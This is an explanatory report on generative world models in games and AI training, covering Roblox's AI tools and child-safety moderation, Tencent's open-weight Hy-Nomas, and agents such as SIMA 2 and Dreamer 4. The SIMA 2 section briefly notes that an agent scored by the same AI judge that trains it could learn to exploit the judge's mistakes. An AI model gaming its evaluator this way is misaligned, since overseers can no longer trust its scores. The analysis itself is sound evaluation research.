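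Rating boards judge most games by what the publisher discloses before release. For a boxed game in North America, the publisher answers a questionnaire and sends the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) a video that includes the game's most extreme content. Trained raters watch the video. For many downloaded games, the developer fills in a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition, and software uses the answers to assign ratings for different countries.

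Both methods depend on the developer knowing what is in the game. The developer does know this for a scene exported from Marble, so a studio that uses generation only during development can answer the questions as before. A studio that generates scenes during play can't film the most extreme content, because the game may not have generated it yet.

How serious this is depends on what the model has learned. Muse learned from one game, so most of what it generates will resemble fights that a rater could have watched in the original. It can generate a wider range of content if players can insert their own images, as they can in the Demonstrator, but a studio could leave that feature out. A general model such as Genie has no comparable limit, so a filter would have to impose one.

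For online games, the ESRB warns buyers that it doesn't rate interactions between players. If a ratings board treated generated scenes the same way, the label would leave out much of what a child sees. Rating the limits that the studio promises to enforce would be more useful. The board could have testers try to break those limits, and require a new assessment whenever the studio replaces the model. This would cost more than a questionnaire, and small developers would find it hardest to afford.

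### Whose work changes

A chief executive interviewed by Kanervisto and colleagues described how a studio made a vampire and a level for it. An artist drew several versions and then spent days sculpting the chosen one in 3D. An animator prepared it for movement. A programmer needed about a month to develop its behaviour, and a level designer and an environment artist then built the level.

Marble does part of the environment artist's job and builds the rough layout that a level designer would otherwise make by hand. The programmer's work is less likely to be replaced, because neither Marble nor Muse writes reliable game rules. Muse is meant for the stages when teams develop and discard ideas, which can take up to half of a game's development time. Saving time there could let a team try more ideas or let its employer hire fewer artists. It isn't clear from the interviews and tests which is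 more likely.

Kanervisto and colleagues respond to such worries by saying that people should stay in control. They argue that researchers have focused too much on how efficiently a model completes a task, a measure that is useful mainly for automating human work. The Demonstrator keeps people in control by offering continuations and leaving the choice to the designer. But a well-designed interface does not stop a manager who wants to cut costs from using the same continuations to justify a smaller team.

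Phil Spencer, then the head of Microsoft's games business, had suggested that AI could preserve classic games by making them playable on new devices. Walker thought the Quake II demonstration showed a misunderstanding of what makes games work, and its faults support this criticism. A preserved copy of Quake II has to deal the right damage and continue after the lift. Microsoft Research made a more modest claim than Spencer, saying visitors should think of the demonstration as "playing the model as opposed to playing the game".

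Windows Central's *Gaming stocks tank as investors panic over Google’s Genie 3 AI* observed that players reject AI in games while investors sell a company's shares because AI exists. A publisher that announces an AI tool to reassure its shareholders may therefore annoy its players.

Players also supplied the training data for Muse. They accepted a licence agreement when they first logged in to Bleeding Edge, and the researchers removed their Xbox identities from the recordings. An ethics board approved this use, but accepting a licence in order to start a game is a weak form of consent to training an AI model. Consent was stronger for Quake II, because Microsoft used testers who knew they were recording play to train a model. But the arrangement may be less comfortable for the testers, since recordings of how they explore a level could also help train the agents that take over part of their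 work.

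## Roblox: generated worlds shared with children

On Roblox, users make games for one another, and many of the players are children. The maker may also be a child, perhaps a twelve-year-old who publishes a game on the day they think of it, whereas a studio can test its game before release. Roblox averaged 138 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Takahashi's *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls* (2026). Its chief executive, David Baszucki, told shareholders that about 30% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use it every day, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026). A published Roblox game can have an audience within minutes, unlike a private session in Project Genie.

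### From a prompt to an object, a scene or a game

Most of Roblox's tools produce 3D objects and code for a game engine rather than predicting frames as Genie does, so a generated door is still there when a moderator looks at it the next day.

Roblox's 3D model, Cube, turns a prompt into a single object, such as a pair of pink sunglasses. A newer tool, Procedural Models, makes objects with adjustable measurements, so a creator could ask for a staircase and add steps later without generating it again.

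Roblox also generates objects that work, and calls this 4D generation. The system starts from a schema, a list of the parts an object must have (Roblox, 2026). The schema for cars requires a body and four separate wheels. Cube generates the five shapes, and the system adapts ready-made scripts to their size so that the wheels turn on both a truck and a tiny racing car. The beta began with one other schema, for objects made of a single piece.

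A creator can let players write these prompts during the game. In Wish Master, by the developer Laksh, players wished for cars, planes and flying dragons, and generated more than 160,000 objects during early access. Roblox reports that players who used the feature played 64% longer on average, though keen players may have been more likely to try it.

Build makes a basic game from a conversation on a phone. A user can type "Let's make a cozy adventure game set in a dense forest", try the result, ask for changes and publish it. For users of Roblox Studio, the platform's full program for making games, the company has added Scene Generation. It turns text or a picture into an editable place in two or three minutes, and creators can generate rooms separately and join them, according to Igromania's *Создавать игры в Roblox станет проще с ИИ-инструментами* (2026).

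Roblox Reality, one of two further projects that use world models, leaves the game in the engine and has a video model repaint the picture, much as ONEIRA does with its table of objects. *Roblox Reality brings greater realism to Roblox graphics* (Takahashi, 2026) describes a stage demonstration in September in which the Roblox executive Anupam Singh added the northern lights to a running game, then used a reference picture to make it sunny. The game's code and objects stayed the same. In April, according to Roblox (2026), the model did not yet run in real time. Two months later, the company bought the team and technology of Morpheus AI, whose founder, Xun Huang, invented the Self-Forcing training method. When it announced the purchase, Roblox (2026) said the remaining hurdles were latency, consistency and quality.

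The other project, "real-time dreaming", would generate the playable world itself from text or a picture. An internal version ran at 16 frames a second in February, according to RoboHorizon's *Roblox Unveils AI That Can Dream Up Playable Worlds in Real Time* (2026).

| Tool | What it makes | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | Single objects | Beta since 2025, in Studio and during play |
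| 4D generation | Objects that work | Beta, open to all creators since February |
| Procedural Models | Objects with adjustable measurements | Studio beta since April |
| Build | Basic games | Public test since July, in four countries by October |
| Scene Generation | Editable places | Studio beta since November |
| Roblox Reality | A repainted picture of a running game | Announced; MMOHuts' *Roblox says its new AI-powered “Reality” upscaler could arrive in early form* gives 2027 |
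| Real-time dreaming | A world generated as the player moves | Research |

The tools children can use today produce worlds that mostly stay the same between visits. Games such as Wish Master are the exception, because players add things that nobody reviewed when the game was published.

### What each check can see

Suppose a twelve-year-old in Auckland uses Build to make a treasure hunt in a school, with lockers, a library and a hidden key. Roblox has several chances to notice a problem before and after she publishes it.

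Software checks images, sounds and 3D models, and people review the doubtful cases. This works well for a pornographic picture on a locker door, but badly when each part is harmless and only the arrangement is harmful. For example, a corridor, a row of lockers and a toy gun can belong to a treasure hunt or to a copy of a real massacre.

Text filters check the title, the description, the chat and the prompts. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* reports that the company's filter for personal information now handles misspellings, coded language and obscure references better. Prompts are harder to filter. Laksh found that Wish Master's players phrased their wishes in ways the developers hadn't expected, and they weren't even trying to get around a filter.

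The code determines what the objects do. A reviewer can read the script that opens the library door, but a script can also be harmless during the review and load something else a week later. With 4D generation, the script may contain only an instruction to make whatever the player asks for, in which case the reviewer cannot tell from reading it what players will get.

Roblox lets age-checked users aged nine and over make games with Build, but at first only players aged 16 and over can play the published games (Roblox, 2026). The Next Web's *Roblox launches Build, a mobile tab* reports that the games need an extended review before they can enter Roblox Kids and Roblox Select, the catalogues for younger players. The review should work for the treasure hunt, because the reviewer walks through the same school as the children. It would fail if the library generated new books for every visitor,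 because the reviewer would not see the books the children see.

Maturity labels, which range from "minimal" to "restricted", depend largely on the creator's answers to a questionnaire, as many age ratings do. Laksh therefore has to fill it in for objects that players haven't wished for yet. Parents learn even less from the rating of the whole app, because ESRB's *What Parents Need to Know About Roblox* gives one Teen rating for everything on it, with the warning "Diverse Content: Discretion Advised".

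Roblox's age checks assess the player, regardless of what the world contains. Since January 2026 Roblox has required users to pass a facial age check before they can chat. By the end of September 64% of daily users worldwide had completed one, according to Mobilegamer.biz, which leaves roughly 50 million who had not. In a reply to Ofcom, Britain's regulator for online safety, Roblox acknowledges that people can get around its rules by borrowing an account or sharing a device. If a user listed as a young child plays like a teenager or an adult for some time, the company may ask for another check.

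Roblox also monitors games while people play them. In August 2025 it announced software that looks for prohibited "scenes", meaning what players do together in a game, and closes servers where too many occur. Of these checks, this one best suits a world that keeps changing, because it doesn't depend on what the world looked like at publication. But some players will already have seen the prohibited scenes by the time a server closes.

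That leaves reports from players. If a child reports an offensive object in Wish Master, Roblox can in principle find the object and the account that asked for it. Roblox Reality would make this harder. The engine's record might show an ordinary corridor when the video model had made it look like a crime scene. To investigate, moderators would need the frames, or at least the prompt and reference picture used to generate them. Singh wants players as well as creators to be able to change a game's surroundings, so those prompts could come from anyone in the school.

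### Abuse that needed no generator

People have misused Roblox's ordinary building tools for years. In April 2025 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that monitors extremism, described a group called Active Shooter Studios whose members recreated real mass shootings, including those at Columbine and Uvalde, as playable maps. In 2023 Singapore's Internal Security Department reported on a 16-year-old who had joined Roblox servers themed on the Islamic State and used footage from them to make propaganda videos.

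Some of the sexual content was easy to find by its title. The complaint that Louisiana's attorney general filed against Roblox on 14 August 2025 listed games called "Escape to Epstein Island" and "Public Bathroom Simulator Vibe". That month, Roblox responded to criticism by restricting games set in private places, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, to adults and older teenagers who had verified their age.

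Grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, has caused the gravest harm. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in July 2024 that American police had arrested at least two dozen people since 2018 who were accused of abducting or abusing victims they had met or groomed through Roblox. One, who developed Roblox games, had a 15-year-old girl driven from Indiana to New Jersey, abused her, and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Roblox sent the American clearing house for suspected child exploitation about 3,000 reports in 2022 and more than 13,000 in 2023. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

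Kentucky sued Roblox in October 2025, and Texas sued in November. Kentucky's attorney general said that games simulating the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk had appeared within weeks of his death. In December a judicial panel assigned the families' federal suits to one judge in California, and Los Angeles County filed its own suit in February 2026. The complaints are allegations, and Roblox disputes that it neglects children's safety. Australia's online safety regulator got Roblox to agree in September 2025 to make the accounts of under-16s private by default and to stop adults from contacting them without a parent's consent.

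### What generation has added so far

The clearest change is in the volume of new content. Baszucki told shareholders in October that the number of objects and other assets uploaded each day had tripled in a month. Users of Build had published more than 70,000 games in about three months. Takahashi (2026) reports in *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI* that a game made almost entirely with AI had entered the top ten by the end of September. Roblox's 80% figure includes any game that used AI to speed up its creation, so it is a poor guide to how many popular games began as a prompt.

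None of this is evidence that abuse has increased. The shooting maps, the sexual games and the grooming cases didn't depend on generation, and neither Roblox's figures nor the reports on Build include an example of a prohibited world made with Build. But Build had been available for only three months in a few small markets, and outsiders can't see how many games Roblox refused.

Generation could make the shooting maps harder to keep off Roblox. When someone re-uploads a map that Roblox has deleted, software can recognise the copy by comparing its parts with those of the deleted version. A generator could produce a new school each time, with different walls and code, so the comparison would find no match. The work of building a map must also discourage some makers now, and a generator would do most of it for them.

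Generation probably matters less for grooming, because an adult who wants to befriend a child needs a way to talk to the child, and any popular game provides one. A generated object might serve as a gift, but so can the items that players already buy. Age checks and chat limits address grooming more directly than inspecting generated objects does.

### A million worlds a day

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose users publish a million worlds a day, 0.1% of them contain prohibited material, and Roblox's checks catch 95% of those. The number that remains is

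1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50

prohibited worlds a day, or about 18,000 a year.

Suppose the checks also wrongly flag 1% of the 999,000 harmless worlds. That makes 9,990 wrongful blocks a day, more than ten for each of the 950 prohibited worlds that the checks stop. People could correct these mistakes, but reviewing all 10,940 flagged worlds at five minutes each would take 114 reviewers a full eight-hour day. A stricter check might catch 99% of the prohibited worlds and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. It would then miss 10 prohibited worlds a day and wrongly block 49,950 games made by children and other creators.

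These figures apply only if a world doesn't change after Roblox checks it. If each of the million worlds had 100 visits a day and generated a new scene on every visit, Roblox would have 100 million scenes to check each day. At the same error rates, the checks would miss 5,000 prohibited scenes a day and wrongly interrupt almost a million visits.

Build is much smaller, with 70,000 games in three months, or about 750 a day. At the same invented rates, screening would miss one prohibited game roughly every 27 days and wrongly block seven or eight games a day, which a small team could handle. That is a good reason to test Build in New Zealand before opening it to the United States.

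The harm also depends on how many people visit the prohibited worlds that moderation misses. One that reaches the top ten does more damage than fifty with no players. Roblox could check a world again each time its audience grows tenfold, and have a person review it before it reaches thousands of players. The company says its recommendations favour games that people keep returning to, which should keep most bad games obscure. But members of a group like Active Shooter Studios can find one another's maps without recommendations.

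AI could also help with the inspection. Roblox plans a playtesting agent to find bugs. It is also developing computer-controlled characters that imitate more kinds of player behaviour (Roblox, 2026). The company could send several hundred of these characters through a new world before any child enters, and instruct some of them to request forbidden objects.

### Roblox's figures on safety

Roblox concedes that "no system is perfect" and points to its continuing work on protection. Its Sentinel software looks for early signs of grooming and other dangers to children. According to PocketGamer.biz, nearly 70% of the cases of potential child endangerment that Roblox detected in the year to 7 August 2026 came from Sentinel's early detection, which suggests that the software finds many cases before anyone reports them. The figure doesn't measure what share of all cases Roblox finds, because it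 excludes those that nobody detected.

The company has also released three tools for others to use: Sentinel, a voice chat filter that covers 30 languages, and a filter for personal information. None of them checks whether a generated school resembles a real one.

Safety measures have cost Roblox money. MMOHuts reports that age checks and other child safety measures lowered the company's growth forecast for 2026, and Mobilegamer.biz writes that Roblox's safety and moderation tools have reduced engagement. Daily users in the third quarter were 9% below the year before, partly because two huge hits had raised the 2025 figure. Roblox's willingness to accept these losses suggests that it wants to do more than reassure regulators.

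### What young creators gain

The basic version of Build is free and needs only a phone, so the girl in Auckland can make her treasure hunt without a computer or programming knowledge. She can later open the same project in Studio and learn how the lock on the library door works. Build has about 500,000 users and 70,000 published games, so at most about one user in seven has published anything. The others may have given up, or they may have enjoyed making games without publishing them.

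A few creators earn a living. Covering Companies' *Roblox Wants to Grow Up* (2025) cites an estimate by BMO Capital Markets that developers would earn $1.36 billion in 2025, nearly 48% more than in 2024. More than 17,000 people exchanged the platform's currency for cash in 2024, receiving about $54,000 each on average. Individual earnings must vary widely, since a handful of hits attract so many of the players, and the average doesn't show how much of the money went to minors. Easy generation lets more children compete for this money, but it also fills the platform with rival games.

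A twelve-year-old probably cares more about having classmates play her game than about the money. She can share it with friends while she works on it, but most of her class can't play the published version until Roblox completes the extended review. If that review takes weeks, or a filter wrongly rejects the game because its school resembles a shooting map, she may lose interest before they get to play.

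## Tencent's Hy-Nomas: a world model anyone can download

In October 2026 the Chinese company Tencent released Hy-Nomas, a world model with open weights, which means that anyone may download its parameters and run it on their own machine. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people change the model and sell what they make with it. Roblox can inspect a child's treasure hunt because the game runs on its servers, but no company can do this when people run a world model at home.

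### A world made in segments

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built Hy-Nomas around a video network with 8 billion parameters. They started from HunyuanVideo 1.5, an earlier Tencent model that makes fixed clips, and trained it to continue a video from its own output. They then cut the number of passes through the network from 100 to four per segment.

Hy-Nomas generates video in segments, each several seconds long. Before each one, the user types an instruction or steers the camera with the keyboard and mouse. A language model called the Prompt Enhancer receives the request and the video so far, and writes a detailed description and a duration for the next segment. The video network generates the segment from that description.

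During development, the model tended to repeat earlier actions. If a user typed "the fox opens the red door" and then "the fox goes upstairs", the fox might open the door again on the stairs, because the old instruction was still available to the network. Chen and colleagues now separate descriptions from instructions. The description of the red door stays available for the rest of the run, while the instruction to open it applies only to the seconds when the fox should open it.

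The network's context, the amount of video and text it can take into account at once, holds 360,000 tokens. One token covers 32 by 32 pixels over four frames. A minute of video at 1,280 by 704 pixels and 24 frames a second therefore needs

(1280 / 32) × (704 / 32) × (1440 / 4) = 40 × 22 × 360 = 316,800 tokens

which leaves some room for text. With the 16-by-16 compression of HunyuanVideo 1.5, the same minute would have taken four times as many.

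### What one graphics card can do

Chen and colleagues adapted the model to run on a single RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A 100-second video in seven segments needed 20.53 gibibytes. To save memory, the software stores numbers less precisely, moves idle parts of the model to the computer's ordinary memory, and keeps only a limited stretch of past video on the card. Because of this last limit, a user who returns to a room from the start of a long run may find it changed.

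They don't report how long the card took to generate those 100 seconds, so it is unclear whether anyone could play the world at home. Seven segments in 100 seconds allow a new instruction only about every 14 seconds. Segments can be shorter, and lasted two to four seconds in Tencent's camera test, but Genie 4 responds to a key press within half a second. Hy-Nomas roughly matches Genie 4 in resolution and length, and has no sound.

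The 8 billion parameters also exclude the Prompt Enhancer, which has 27 billion. At one byte per parameter, the Prompt Enhancer alone would not fit on the card. A home user would have to compress it further, run it on another machine or write the detailed descriptions by hand.

### How it compares in quality

Tencent had groups of three trained annotators compare Hy-Nomas with three other systems in 280 test cases. In the 60 cases with typed instructions, the annotators judged that Hy-Nomas followed the instructions better than Alibaba's hosted Happy Oyster 65% of the time and better than LingBot-World v2, which people can also download, 75% of the time. The second result is less impressive because LingBot-World v2 normally chooses among suggestions written by another model, and Tencent had to adapt it to accept free text. Genie 3 was not in this part of the test because its official interface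 takes no typed instructions during a run.

Genie 3 did better on memory. In each test, the camera turned away from a distinctive object, such as a red toolbox, and then turned back. Hy-Nomas preserved the scene better than Genie 3 in 8 of 60 cases and worse in 18, with no difference in the other 34. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the result is moderate evidence that Genie 3 has better memory.

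Tencent chose the test cases and gave the first frame from Hy-Nomas to competing models that needed an opening picture. The annotators did not rate picture quality. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they tested the home-use version. They warn that its shortcuts can cause small differences that become more noticeable with each segment.

### A hundred examples for a new purpose

A studio or laboratory can specialise the model by training a small set of additional weights, a method called LoRA. Chen and colleagues recommend on the order of 100 examples. They tried it with 128 videos of a two-armed robot performing tasks, filmed from the robot's viewpoint. The original model confused robot arms with human hands because its training data included so much first-person video of people. The specialised version drew the arms properly and showed a cup deforming under a gripper.

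These examples were selected, and no success rate is given for them. The model still takes text and camera movements as input, so an engineer can't enter joint angles and see what the arm would do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that controlling a robot would require videos paired with the robot's actions and tests of whether the predictions help the robot complete tasks.

Specialising the model can also damage its other abilities. After training on cinematic footage, the model produced more plausible physics in 46% of comparisons and less plausible in 13%. But its camera control was worse in 37% and better in 19%, perhaps because the new footage contained too few kinds of camera movement. A game studio that trains the model for a particular look should test the controls again afterwards.

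### Safeguards that need an operator

Google can check a subscriber's age or stop a session because every Genie world runs on Google's hardware, but the only operator of a private copy of Hy-Nomas is the person using it.

| Safeguard | Who applies it | Effect on a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account and age checks | Operator | None |
| Filters on prompts and pictures | Operator | Only those the user chooses to run |
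| Reports from users | Operator | None, until someone posts the video on a platform |
| Withdrawal of access | Operator | None, because the user already has the files |
| Filtering of training data | Developer, before release | Limits what the model has learned |
| Licence terms | Developer, at release | Bind the user legally, but someone has to enforce them |
| Staged release | Developer, before release | Gives time to find problems before the files are public |

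Filtering the training data is the most promising of these for an open model, because its effect is part of the weights. Tencent's filters removed clips that were too short, blurred, static or nearly identical to others. Chen and colleagues mention no filter for harmful content, and their technical report has no section on safety. Tencent may have filtered out such material without describing it. Outsiders can't check, because Tencent released the weights, code and benchmarks but not the training videos.

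Tencent would have been well equipped to filter the training videos. A vision model had already labelled each one by its content, such as the kind of movement or object handling it showed, and could have labelled nudity and violence as well. A robotics laboratory would lose nothing if sexual material were left out, but leaving out children would be a much greater loss, since a game set in a school needs them. Filtering also has limits, because a model can combine things it learned from separate harmless videos into something harmful. It is unknown how well the effect of filtering would last when other people train Hy-Nomas further.

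The licence does even less, because Apache 2.0 contains no list of prohibited uses and Tencent cannot revoke it from someone who follows its terms. It mainly requires people who pass the model on to include the licence and mark their changes. Tencent's licence for the original HunyuanVideo was stricter and granted no rights in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Such restrictions influence companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but do little to stop an anonymous person with a graphics card, who is already breaking the criminal law if the material is illegal.

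Tencent released its language model Hy4 in stages. Tencent (2026) launched it on 4 November and promised the weights and system cards (documents that describe a model and its tests) in the following days. The weights came out on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Sixteen days give outsiders some time to find serious problems, but the delay is only useful if the company is willing to hold back the weights when they do. Chen and colleagues describe no comparable trial of Hy-Nomas.

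### Misuse of image and video generators

The most serious documented misuse of image and video generators is making child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, reported in January 2026 that it had identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It placed 65% of them in the most severe category under British law. The charity counts only what its analysts find, so the total is higher, and better detection could explain part of the increase. But the increase is far too large for that to be the main reason, and video generators improved greatly in the same period.

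In February 2026, UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that images of at least 1.2 million children had been turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year.

In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. The vast majority came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it had collected for training AI. The figures therefore measure how much of this material a developer can pick up from the internet rather than how much AI generates. They are a strong argument for filtering training data.

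These figures don't separate downloadable models from hosted ones. The Internet Watch Foundation has said that offenders adapt freely available models, but hosted services can fail too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. After an outcry, its operator xAI restricted the feature for everyone, which nobody could have done for a model on people's own computers.

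No publicly known case involves an interactive world, either downloaded or hosted. This is only weak evidence that the risk is small, because Hy-Nomas had been public for only about two months by early December, and an investigator who finds a video usually can't tell whether its maker steered through a world or typed a single prompt.

### What people gain from an open model

Independent researchers need open models to learn why a world model fails. Users of a hosted service see only its output, and the company can replace the model halfway through a study. With the weights, researchers can repeat a run exactly and change one part of the network at a time. Yang and colleagues, from five universities, could add their table of doors and other objects to a world model because they could download and train the video model MiniMax-H3. Safety researchers could use Hy-Nomas to measure how often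 a harmless prompt leads to a disturbing scene.

For a small studio, cost and secrecy matter more. The RTX 4090 originally sold for $1,599, about the price of 264 minutes of Genie 4. A studio that works on its own machines also doesn't have to upload an unannounced character to another company. Robotics groups can specialise the model for their own laboratory's robot arm, if they need pictures of a task rather than a precise simulation. Nobody can raise the price or shut the model down in the middle of a project.

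Open weights reduce users' dependence on a few firms but don't end it. A small team can adapt Hy-Nomas with 128 videos, but it couldn't have trained the model, which involved splitting each long sequence across eight processors and running many of these eight-processor groups in parallel. If Tencent stops releasing successors, users will still have the current model, but it will gradually fall behind newer ones.

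### How much this release adds

Whether Tencent should have released Hy-Nomas depends on what it lets people do that they could not do before. It adds very little for making short clips, because Tencent Hunyuan's *HunyuanVideo 1.5* was already available and runs with 14 gigabytes of graphics memory, less than Hy-Nomas needs.

Interactive worlds also predate Hy-Nomas. *HY-World 1.5*, a report by Tencent's Hunyuan group, presents a model that responds in real time and has a public code repository. *H3-World* reports that 8,000 gameplay clips were enough to train the video generator MiniMax-H3 to respond to a keyboard. The added weights equal 0.199% of the original model, so a company that releases an ordinary video generator should expect others to make it interactive.

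Hy-Nomas makes it easier to direct a continuous scene of a minute or more with a series of typed instructions. This matters most for deception, such as the false video of a burning pharmacy. Chen and colleagues do not describe a watermark. The extra length probably matters less for sexual abuse material, because a clip of a few seconds already does severe harm.

The benefits are also smaller by the same comparison. Researchers who wanted to study a downloadable world model already had LingBot-World v2, and small studios had several video models to adapt. Hy-Nomas gives them better control by text, a documented recipe for specialising the model, and a public set of test cases. Its licence also allows laboratories in Europe and South Korea to use it, whereas the original HunyuanVideo licence excluded them. These gains are moderate, but on present evidence they seem to outweigh the small added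 risk. Tencent could have reduced that risk further, with little effect on legitimate users, by excluding sexual material from training and saying so.

However, if developers compare each release only with the previous one, many small advances can add up to a large one without any developer having a reason to stop. Developers could guard against this by also comparing a new model with those available two or three years earlier, and by agreeing in advance which abilities would make them keep the weights private.

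They would also need to measure the risk directly, which is difficult for abuse material because in many countries even testers commit a crime by generating it. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce it. Such tests are most useful before the weights are published, while the developer can still retrain the model or cancel the release.

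## Agents trained inside generated worlds: SIMA 2 and Dreamer 4

A person playing in a generated world notices when a door vanishes, but an agent that learns there has nothing to compare that world with, so it learns from the vanishing door as it would from any other event. Researchers accept this risk because practice in a generated world is cheap, since a simulated robot can fall a million times without breaking.

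Google DeepMind published two agents trained inside generated worlds in late 2025. SIMA 2 plays ordinary video games and has also practised in worlds made by Genie 3. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learns a model of Minecraft from recordings and practises only inside that model. Both agents improve through trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that scored well.

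### How SIMA 2 trains itself

SIMA 2 is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model that can also process images. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes how researchers trained the model further on recordings of people playing games. The agent sees only the screen and responds with key presses and mouse movements. Without this extra training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the test tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

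Recordings of people are expensive, so the team also built a training loop that doesn't need these recordings. One Gemini model uses the scene to set a task that the agent can probably manage, such as picking up sticks. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, deducting points for unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The system stores each attempt with its score, and the researchers train the next version of the agent on the stored attempts, then repeat the loop.

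The Gemini judge is needed because a generated world does not record whether the agent has succeeded. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes Google saying that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal". To make the judge more reliable, the researchers adjusted its instructions until its scores matched people's preferences on a small set of recordings.

The first test of the loop was in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never seen. At the start, the agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds, it passed all of them and scored higher on average than people with hours of experience in the game. In a separate run, Gemini chose the tasks and concentrated on the agent's weak points, such as the crafting menu. The resulting agent, following a person's instructions, built a shelter within an hour, which the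 original SIMA 2 had not managed.

In worlds generated by Genie 3, the team trained the agent on tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in natural landscapes. Its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, so some of what the agent learned carried over to a different kind of scene.

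These were mostly navigation tasks. Hafner and colleagues note that Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" command, so an agent can practise little besides navigation.

The scores are also less reliable because a Gemini judge both trained the agent and measured its improvement. If the judge mistakes red umbrellas for mushrooms, the agent can learn to walk to umbrellas and its test score will still rise. The shelter in ASKA is better evidence because the game's code determines whether a shelter stands. The SIMA Team had five people rate each video for some of its other tests, and doing the same for the Genie test would have strengthened the result.

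The agent's final test also took place inside Genie, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new skills work anywhere else. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result but was cautious about robots. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he said the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

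When Google DeepMind announced its agent in *SIMA 2* (2025), it singled out self-improvement as a reason for care and gave access only to a small group of academics and game developers. In August 2026, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presented SIMA 2 as the current agent and named no successor. The next research environment is an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game in which plans can take months, too long for an agent to practise in a generated world that lasts a minute.

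### How Dreamer 4 learns Minecraft without playing it

Dreamer 4 starts from 2,541 hours of recorded play with the matching key presses and mouse movements. Its training has three phases.

In the first phase, a world model learns from these recordings, and only a small share of them need to include actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model achieved 85% of the gain in picture accuracy that it got with actions for all of them. This matters for training on ordinary web video, which usually has no record of actions.

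In the second phase, the same network learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log or making a furnace.

Practice begins in the third phase. Each rollout starts from a moment in the recordings. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next frame, and the reward predictor scores it. Another part of the network estimates how much reward would still follow after the rollout ends. Training then makes the policy more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected and less likely to repeat the others. The world model no longer changes, and Minecraft doesn't run at any point during training.

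The researchers then put the agent into the real game for 1,000 hour-long sessions, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory.

| Item obtained | After imitation only | After practice in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0.7% |

Practice helped most with the later steps, which appear less often in people's recordings. It also cut the average time successful runs took to reach the iron pickaxe from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. The 0.7% rate is based on only seven diamonds, so the exact rate is uncertain, but if practice had made no difference, a result of seven diamonds with practice and none without would occur less than 2% of the time.

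During the test, the researchers guided Dreamer 4 through a fixed list of 25 steps that starts with ten logs and ends with mining diamonds, so it did not have to work out the sequence itself. Carrying out the steps is still hard, since experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions.

The final test took place in the real game, so it shows that much of what the agent learned in the model was true of Minecraft. In a separate test of the model itself, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. In the larger version of Oasis, the person completed five, partly because Oasis tended to add structures that the player had never built. Dreamer 4's model still has obvious faults. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes change.

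### How small errors add up

Suppose engineers want to know how much reward a fixed policy will collect in H steps. They run it in a world model and add up the rewards, each between 0 and 1. At every step the model makes a small error e, the largest difference between the probability the model gives to any next event and the true probability. For example, if a bridge has a 99.9% chance of holding and the model puts it at 100%, e is 0.001.

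At the start, the generated run and the real one are in the same situation. Each step adds a chance of at most e that they part, so after t steps the chance that they have parted is at most te. Once they have parted, the rewards at that step can differ by at most 1. The expected difference at step t is therefore no more than te, and the total over all steps is no more than

e × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = eH(H − 1)/2

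With e = 0.001 and H = 100, the model's estimate of the total is off by at most 4.95 out of 100. With H = 1,000, the limit is 499.5 out of 1,000. Ten times as many steps allow about a hundred times the error, because an early mistake can affect every later step.

Real errors can come close to this limit if the consequences of a mistake are permanent. For example, an agent might earn a point for each step it takes along a bridge that has a 0.1% chance of collapsing at every step. A model that never predicts a collapse would predict 1,000 points for 1,000 steps, but in reality the agent would average about 632, because it earns nothing after a collapse. If it could climb back up and lose only one point each time, the model would be wrong by only about one point. Leaving out a rare hazard can therefore make the estimate badly wrong, even though drift in the colour of the sky may do no harm at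 all.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Both runs start in the same situation, and the policy responds to it in the same way.
- The description of the situation includes everything that affects what happens next.
- The model scores each situation correctly. If its reward is also wrong by up to r per step, the limit grows by rH.
- The error is at most e in every situation the policy could reach. An average over the recordings isn't enough.

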